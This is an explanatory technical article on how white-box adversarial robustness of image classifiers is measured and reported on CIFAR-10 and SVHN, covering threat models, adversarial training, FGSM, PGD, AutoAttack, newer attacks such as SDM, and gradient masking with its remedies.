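# White-box adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN: how it is measured, how it is reported, and what counts as state of the art

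## Two image datasets, an attacker with full access, and two scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Image classifiers are very prone to this. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained an ordinary neural network to read digits in photographs of house numbers. It got 84% of the test images right, but 17% after an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1% of its range.

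Adversarial robustness is the ability to stay correct under changes of this kind. Researchers usually measure it by attacking a trained model and counting the test images it still classifies correctly. The attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it to find the direction of change in each pixel value that hurts the model most. Researchers run this test on a few image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which are two of the smallest.

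### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 one-byte numbers. According to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, a web page by Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's three makers, 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 5,000 and 1,000 per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and pickups belong to neither. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto made the dataset in 2009 to evaluate generative models.

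Netzer, Wang and colleagues presented SVHN (Street View House Numbers) in 2011 in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. The dataset contains over 600,000 single digits from Google Street View photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk located and transcribed the digits. In the cropped version, each digit fills a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the same format as for CIFAR-10, with three bytes per pixel. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the unmodified test set at 98.0% and attributed most errors to blur, low resolution and confusion between digit and background.

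SVHN also has an "extra" set of 531,131 training digits, which are easier. To collect so many, the team raised the confidence threshold of the software that detected house numbers. This made its detections five times as precise, but it found only about half as many of the real signs, and those tended to be the clearer ones. A defence that also trains on the extra set sees about eight times as many digits as one that doesn't, so an SVHN score needs a note on whether the extra set was used.

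| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Content | animals and vehicles | digits 0 to 9 |
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 73,257, plus 531,131 "extra" |
| Test images | 10,000 | 26,032 |
| Largest class in the test set | 10% | about 20% (the digit 1) |
| Weight of one test image | 0.01 points | 0.004 points |

Class balance affects how to interpret low scores. A model that gives every image the same answer is immune to attack, since changing the pixels never changes its output. Such a model has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it can get about 20% by always answering "1", based on the class shares in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020). Wong and Kolter's network scored lower than that under attack, at 17%. Networks do sometimes end up in this state. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*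 (2017), which was not about attacks, describes one that drifted during training into labelling most SVHN digits as "1".

Researchers still use such small images largely because the main defence, adversarial training, takes a lot of computation: it attacks the training images afresh throughout training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that one training iteration with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Images of 3,072 numbers keep the total manageable for most laboratories. CIFAR-10 also remains hard in this setting. Bartoldson and colleagues call it a "toy" dataset, and the best models correctly classify close to 100% of its unmodified test images, but their own best model, a record when they published it, classified 74% correctly under attack.

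### What the attacker knows

A robustness score is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and what changes the attacker may make to the image.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights. Chang, He and Li (2018), in *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the opposite extreme, a black-box attacker who knows neither and cannot query the model. In a transfer attack, such an attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the resulting images also fool the target. Many papers also call an attack black-box if the attacker can query the target and read its outputs but has no access to its gradients.

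Access to a network's own gradients can lower its score greatly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps. The network scored 87.3% without an attack and 50.0% after seven steps that used its own gradients. It scored 64.2% when the seven steps used the gradients of an independent copy, with the same architecture and training method but a different random start, and 86.0% when they used those of a copy trained only on ordinary images.

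So one network could have a robust accuracy of 50%, 64% or 86%, depending on how much the attacker knows. The white-box figure is the only one that does not depend on hiding anything from the attacker. It is also the most demanding in principle, because an attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can and more. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, therefore assumes that the attacker knows the model completely.

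### How much the attacker may change

The rest of the threat model is a limit on the change. Write the image as a vector $x$ of 3,072 numbers and the change as a vector $\delta$ of the same length, so that the model receives $x+\delta$. Two measures of the size of $\delta$ are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The changes whose norm is at most a budget ε form a ball of radius ε. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

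The budget is written as a fraction of 255 because the file format stores each value as a byte, a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides it by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower a value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since the attack has to stay within the legal range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values by that much at once, each in its own direction, which makes the attack strong. Some papers, including Mądry and colleagues', write the same budget as ε = 8, on the scale of 0 to 255.

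Robust accuracy in one norm is no substitute for robust accuracy in the other, because at these budgets neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels per value if it is spread evenly over the image, or 127 levels, half the full range, if it is concentrated on one value.

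Croce and colleagues take their perturbation budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every change in the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues dispute that this holds for all images at 8/255. A budget can be too large. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so the 70% can only reflect a weak attack.

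### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class to which the model gives its highest score on image $x$, and let the test set consist of $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Write $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathcal S$ for the ball of allowed changes. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

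$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \mathcal S} \mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big].$$

The minimum in the second formula makes robust accuracy a worst-case measure. An image scores 1 only if the model classifies it correctly under every change $\delta$ in the ball. The ball includes $\delta = 0$, so an image the model misclassifies without any attack scores 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

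Nobody can compute the second formula exactly for a large network. Even if the attacker may only use whole pixel levels, one CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ versions within 8/255. A shortcut is unlikely, since Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators instead search for a $\delta$ that makes the model misclassify the image. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. The robust accuracy that a paper reports is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and for a given model and threat model, later attacks can lower the best known bound but never raise it.

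The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack of one gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. All three numbers are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy for the same weights at the same budget, but only the lowest is very informative about the model. A robust accuracy reported without the name of the attack is therefore close to useless.

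A robustness certificate proves that no change in the ball can make the model misclassify a given image, so the share of test images with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Wong and Kolter trained a small SVHN network to be provably robust. According to their results table, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) is between 59.3%, the share of images certified, and 66.3%, the share that survived PGD.

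### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$. It depends on the model's weights $\theta$, the altered image $x+\delta$ and $y$. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any change $\delta$ in the ball $\mathcal S$ can produce, and an attack tries to find that change. $\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}$ is the average over pairs of image and label from the data distribution $\mathcal D$, though in practice the average is taken over the training set. $\rho(\theta)$ is therefore the average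 loss under the worst allowed attack, and the outer minimization is the search for the weights that make it smallest.

Formulations of this type go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on the subject from 1939 onwards. The loss replaces the 0-or-1 count in robust accuracy because that count is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient.

Training then alternates between the two halves. For each batch, the program attacks the images using the current weights, which approximates the inner maximum, and then takes a normal training step on the attacked images. For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, inside a ball of radius 8 levels.

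It isn't obvious that this second step is valid, because the best $\delta$ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum, the gradient at the attacked image gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Real networks don't quite meet either condition, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The argument for the method is therefore mostly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues trained this way, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

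Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 architecture that reached 87.3% with it reaches 95.2% when trained on ordinary images. The method also needs a strong inner attack and a large enough network. Networks trained against FGSM with a large budget learned to resist FGSM examples but had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task well from unmodified data. On SVHN, a training run that failed in this way could still show a robust accuracy of about 20%.

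## Running the attack: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

A white-box attack uses gradients to search the ball of allowed changes. It computes the gradients by backpropagation, as in training, but holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the 3,072 pixel values. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the number of gradient steps is a fair first measure of the compute an attack needs.

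### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method in 2014. It computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value goes up by 8 levels if its gradient is positive and down by 8 if it is negative. The software then clips the results to the range 0 to 255.

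The FGSM formula comes from treating the loss as linear inside the ball. If $g$ is the gradient at $x$, then $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each term of the sum depends on the change to only one pixel value and is largest at $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, so FGSM's change maximizes the approximate loss. The approximation can be good for small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM often gives images close to those from PGD.

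FGSM is usually a poor attack at 8/255, so a good FGSM score is very weak evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, trained only on ordinary images, kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 4.1% under seven steps of PGD. When they trained the same architecture on FGSM images, it scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. That 95.1% is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 90.3%, though true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. They attribute this to "label leaking", in which FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network can overfit to them.

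### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name is standard, although the attack climbs the loss.) It usually begins at a random point $x^0$ in the ball and then repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm this is simple. As Chang and colleagues write it, the software clips each value $x_i$ separately to the interval from $\max(0,x_i-\varepsilon)$ to $\min(1,x_i+\varepsilon)$. The interval always surrounds the original value, so the change can't build up beyond the budget however many steps the attack takes.

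Take one pixel value of 100/255, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. In levels, the allowed interval runs from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts the value at 105 and the gradient signs are as follows:

| Step | Gradient sign | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 105 |
| 1 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | − | 106 | 106 |
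| 5 | + | 108 | 108 |

The projection acts in steps 2 and 3, where the value would otherwise go past 108/255. The sign of the gradient for this value can flip, as in step 4, because the gradient also depends on the other 3,071 values, which are changing too. After five steps the value is 108/255, a change of 8/255.

For the ℓ2 norm, the attack usually steps along the gradient after scaling it to length 1. If the total change $\delta$ is then longer than the budget $\varepsilon$, the projection multiplies it by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. This shrinks all 3,072 entries by the same factor, whereas the ℓ∞ projection clips each entry separately.

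The step size needs care. The basic iterative method, an older method related to PGD, divides the budget evenly over its $T$ steps, so a value reaches the edge of its interval only if its gradient sign never changes. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) notes that PGD differs in that it can take steps larger than $\varepsilon/T$. Mądry and colleagues use 2-level steps, so crossing the full 16-level interval takes eight steps. Their attack with seven steps therefore can't move a value from one end to the other, which may partly explain why twenty steps worked better.

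A restart runs the whole attack again from another random point, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. Mądry and colleagues measured how restarts and extra steps affect accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network's accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 91.8% under one run of 100 steps, 90.4% under 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. The last attack took 50 times as many gradient steps as the first and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points.

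Madry et al. also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, roughly as far apart as random points in the allowed perturbation ball, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack based only on gradients of the loss would find much better points than PGD. Most later improvements have come from changing the function that the attack maximizes.

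### Which loss to maximize

Like training, an attack needs a substitute for the 0-or-1 count of correct answers, and there are several to choose from. Let $z_j$ be the model's raw score, or logit, for class $j$, and let $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$ be the probability that the model assigns to it. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss used in training:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

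The Carlini-Wagner margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i.$$

It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, added the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

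Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, and the numerator is again the margin. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the model misclassifies the image.

The denominator is there because a model's decisions don't depend on the scale of its logits. If someone multiplies every logit by 100, every image keeps its predicted class and the model is exactly as robust as before. The three losses react differently, as a model with three classes shows (the correct class comes first):

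| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | −2 | −200 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The zero in the table is what makes cross-entropy stall on very confident models. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

With logits of 500, 300 and 100, the runner-up has a probability of about $e^{-200}\approx 10^{-87}$. Networks usually compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the wrong classes' probabilities as 0 and the correct class's as 1. Every coefficient in the formula is then zero, which makes the sign of the gradient zero too. PGD stays where it started, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

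Croce and Hein found that almost every entry in the cross-entropy gradient was zero for a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon et al. (2019). Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Without this rescaling, their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy loss only reduced the network's accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

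Cross-entropy also has a milder problem. Raising it lowers the probability of the correct class, but the model fails only if some other class overtakes the correct one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has 30.25% and its strongest rival 20.24%, so the model is still right, and the loss is 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and the rival 57.45%, so the model is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 1.057. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first version and fails. *SDM* puts the share of such cases on CIFAR-10 at 1.5% to 3%, which is large given that papers report robust accuracy to a hundredth of a point.

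Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, most of them CIFAR-10 networks. With the best overall version of ordinary PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy, 50.42% under the Carlini-Wagner margin and 50.47% under the ratio. The margin had worse failures than the ratio, though. On individual models it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than the ratio did, and never more than 5 points lower. For models trained against ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

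### AutoAttack

By 2020 an evaluator with PGD had to choose a loss, a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts, and a poor choice made the model look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with settings that are the same for every model:

| Attack | Access to the model | Goal | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | white-box | any wrong class, within the budget | 100 iterations |
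| Targeted APGD with the ratio loss | white-box | each of nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | white-box | the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | black-box, sees only output scores | any wrong class, within the budget | up to 5,000 queries |

**APGD** (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. The best fixed step varies a lot between models. With the ratio loss and 100 iterations, one network that Wang and Zhang published in 2019 had 61.40% robust accuracy when the step was a tenth of the budget and 38.23% when it was twice the budget. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the large step was the worst choice, although the difference was under two points.

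APGD always begins with the large step, $2\varepsilon$, which is the full width of the allowed interval. The first step therefore sends every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval, unless the legal range stops it earlier. Later steps also carry some momentum. The attack makes an ordinary PGD step to a point $z^{t+1}$ and then computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big),$$

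so that a quarter of the previous movement continues into the next.

At fixed checkpoints, the program decides whether to halve the step size. In a 100-iteration run, Croce and Hein's rule places these checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The program halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The search explores the ball with large steps during the long first stretch, then refines the best result during the shorter ones.

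APGD's gain over well-tuned PGD is modest. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum), giving every attack equal compute. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with the ratio loss. With the ratio loss, APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53%, compared with 50.47% for the best overall version of PGD. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, whose gradients are unreliable for guiding an attack. PGD with the very large fixed step did best on those models.

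**Targeted APGD** aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time. It maximizes

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2},$$

which grows as the score of class $t$ catches up with that of the correct class. An untargeted attack tends to push the image towards whichever wrong class is closest at the moment, and this may be a dead end. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, nine targets cover all the wrong classes. Targeting matters more than the automatic step size. It lowered the score of the network of Mądry and colleagues from 46.03% to 44.28%, and that of a 2020 network by Kim and Wang from 48.41% to 35.93%, even though the untargeted attack had five random restarts.

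**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary attack) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and the evaluator then checks whether that change fits the budget. The other attacks look for any wrong answer within the budget. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat near the current point and uses gradients of the logits, so it avoids the stalled cross-entropy gradient.

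**Square Attack** is the only component that is not white-box. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve its objective, using only the model's output scores. This is far less efficient than following gradients on an ordinary model, but Croce and Hein included it for models whose gradients don't help the attacker. One example is a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the network's output jump discontinuously. FAB found no adversarial images for it, while targeted APGD reduced its accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%. Square Attack still belongs in a white-box evaluation because an attacker with full access can choose to ignore the gradients.

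An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. If $A_k(x_i)$ is the image that attack $k$ produces from $x_i$, then

$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{k=1,\dots,4}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(A_k(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

The combined figure can be lower than any of the separate ones because the attacks succeed on different images. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the separate scores are 44.75% for APGD with cross-entropy, 44.28% for targeted APGD, 44.75% for FAB and 53.10% for Square Attack. The four attacks together give 44.04%, so on 24 of the 10,000 test images, targeted APGD fails but another attack succeeds. An evaluator who wants only the combined figure can save time by running each attack only on images that all earlier attacks failed on.

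Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, with 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in their own paper. They had used a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 iterations per image. PGD with enough iterations and restarts can therefore match AutoAttack on some models, but it takes much more computation. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

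### How far the number falls

The network of Mądry and colleagues has been through most of these attacks, always at 8/255:

| Attack | Iterations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner margin | 30 | 46.8% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 20 | 45.8% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 44.75% |
| Targeted APGD, ratio loss | 900 | 44.28% |
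| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus up to 5,000 queries | 44.04% |

The last three rows are from Croce and Hein, who measured a clean accuracy of 87.14% on the copy they tested, so the weights may not be the same throughout. Accuracy drops 10.3 points from FGSM to twenty steps of PGD, and the later attacks lower it by another 1.8. For this network, the results support the conjecture that PGD comes close to the best that gradient-based attacks can do. Square Attack, which makes thousands of random guesses without using gradients, lowers accuracy to 53.10%, which is also below the score for FGSM's single gradient step.

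Other networks lose more accuracy at the end of the table. The WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 falls from 73.45% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy to 70.69% under the full AutoAttack set, a difference of 276 test images. The size of the drop also varies enough between models to reverse their order. A 2020 network by Pang and colleagues falls from 57.07% under APGD with cross-entropy to 43.48% under AutoAttack, while one that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019 falls from 51.72% to 49.25%. Two models should therefore only be compared under the same attack.

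### Newer and cheaper attacks

AutoAttack is slow, and several researchers have looked for a single attack that comes close to it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) tests one called BETA, for "best targeted attack", which maximizes the margin of each wrong class over the correct one separately and keeps the most successful result. Targeted APGD uses the same idea but takes many more steps. Robey compared BETA, with only 30 iterations and a single restart, to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

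A preprint from May 2026 by Liu and colleagues goes further in changing the objective. Their attack, SDM (sequential difference maximization), is a response to the images with a high loss and a correct prediction described above. It aims to maximize $P_\tau-P_y$, the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. According to the paper, maximizing this difference directly tends to get stuck, so SDM works in stages, each of which starts where the last one ended. The first stage only lowers $P_y$. As long as the model is still right, stage $n$ then maximizes, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator,

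$$\frac{P_\tau-P_y}{P_\tau-\hat P_n},$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the $n$-th largest probability. Pushing $\hat P_n$ down frees probability for the strongest wrong class. The ratio resembles the difference-of-logits ratio, with probabilities in place of logits. A run of 100 steps consists of two cycles of five stages with ten steps each.

Liu and colleagues tested SDM on ResNet-34 and WideResNet-28-10 networks with four kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 500 steps for each attack, SDM's average success rate on the ResNet-34 networks was 5.04 points higher than PGD's and 4.23 points higher than APGD's. A good part of these gains probably comes from the choice of loss, because PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin also beat APGD on three of the four ResNet-34 networks, by 3.0 to 4.3 points.

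The comparison with AutoAttack is more informative. SDM alone was on average 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack over eight ResNet-34 networks, four for CIFAR-10 and four for the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and used 15% to 20% of the computation. When Liu and colleagues replaced APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack, the modified version was 0.41 points stronger than the original. On ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, AutoAttack took 112 hours on one graphics processor and SDM took 3.1. AutoAttack was 0.21 points stronger on the one model that Liu and colleagues had the resources to test with both.

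SDM looks like a good substitute for AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks and takes less compute, and the modified set suggests that AutoAttack scores are still a few tenths of a point too high. But all these results come from the attack's inventors, who chose the number of cycles, stages and steps by trying combinations on the same datasets and architectures they report on. They say that these settings may need manual adjustment for new datasets and architectures, which AutoAttack was meant to avoid. The paper also claims that SDM beats the other single attacks at every budget, but its results show APGD slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm at budgets of 16/255 and above. The CIFAR tests include no defence with useless gradients, so they give no reason to drop Square Attack.

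### What to state with the score

Someone who reads a robust accuracy should be able to run the same attack again. For an AutoAttack score this takes little: the norm, the budget, the number of test images, and whether the run was the full set or a shortened one. For a PGD score the list is longer:

- the norm and the budget, with the pixel scale;
- the loss, and whether the attack was targeted;
- the number of steps and the step size;
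- whether the attack began at a random point, and the number of restarts;
- the number of test images, and how the authors picked them if they didn't use all of them.

Some papers use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, and Croce and Hein list those models separately. Testing on fewer images increases sampling error. For a model with robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.6 with 1,000.

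If the model has a random component, the report should also include how the attack was adapted to it. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and gave the mean and standard deviation over five classification runs. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can stop them from fooling the model.

A paper can report most of its attack settings in a few lines. For example, *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) evaluates on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, 20 or 50 steps and 10 random restarts, on both cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss. Mądry and colleagues state the steps, step size and budget for their CIFAR-10 results, but their table has no column for restarts, although their MNIST table does.

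## Checking that the attack has not failed

A reported robust accuracy is an upper bound, and it can be far too high. Croce and Hein attacked three published CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and got these accuracies, in percent:

| Network | Clean | Robust, original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan et al., 2020 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
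| Mustafa et al., 2019 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Pang et al., 2020 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

All three networks classify about nine in ten unmodified images correctly and have essentially no robustness. Which attack fails depends on the network. Running only APGD with cross-entropy on the network of Pang and colleagues would have given a robust accuracy of 89%, about 15 points above the 2024 record of Bartoldson and colleagues. Running only FAB on the network of Chan and colleagues would have given 58%. In late 2020, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard also listed one entry with 90.84% clean and 1.35% robust accuracy, and another with 91.03% and 0.00%. A network trained with no defence had 94.78% and 0.00%.

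When an attack fails, the cause is usually gradient masking, where adversarial images exist within the budget but the network's gradients don't lead the attacker to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the design of a defence rather than from training. They found three mechanisms: steps with missing or wrong derivatives, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

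### Steps that block the gradient

Many defences process the image before classifying it, and some of this processing has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the derivative is zero and PGD doesn't move. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can raise the value from 100 to 108, which the defence rounds to 112. The network's input then changes by 16 levels, twice the budget. The rounding has made this value easier to attack, but an evaluator who ran only naive PGD would still count the image as robust.

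Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the blocked step $g$ with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If $g$ changes the image only a little, the identity function will do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

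In the rounding example, the attack computes the gradient at 96 and applies it to 100. A first step of 2 levels, to 102, leaves the network's input at 96, but by 106 the rounded value is 112. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective on one defence and failed completely on another.

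Athalye and colleagues also attacked thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence by Buckman and colleagues that turns each pixel value into a row of bits. With ten bits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each bit is a step function of the pixel value, which gives no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a ramp on the backward pass. Buckman and colleagues had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combination did worse because the network was trained against a weak attack. The original results already contained a sign of this weakness. Adversarial images made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did, although a white-box attack should be stronger.

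Some gradients are blocked by accidental numerical errors. For example, the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network rounds to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes another case, in which a defence based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$. Mathematically this does nothing, but it makes the gradients numerically unstable, and the attack succeeded once the operation was removed.

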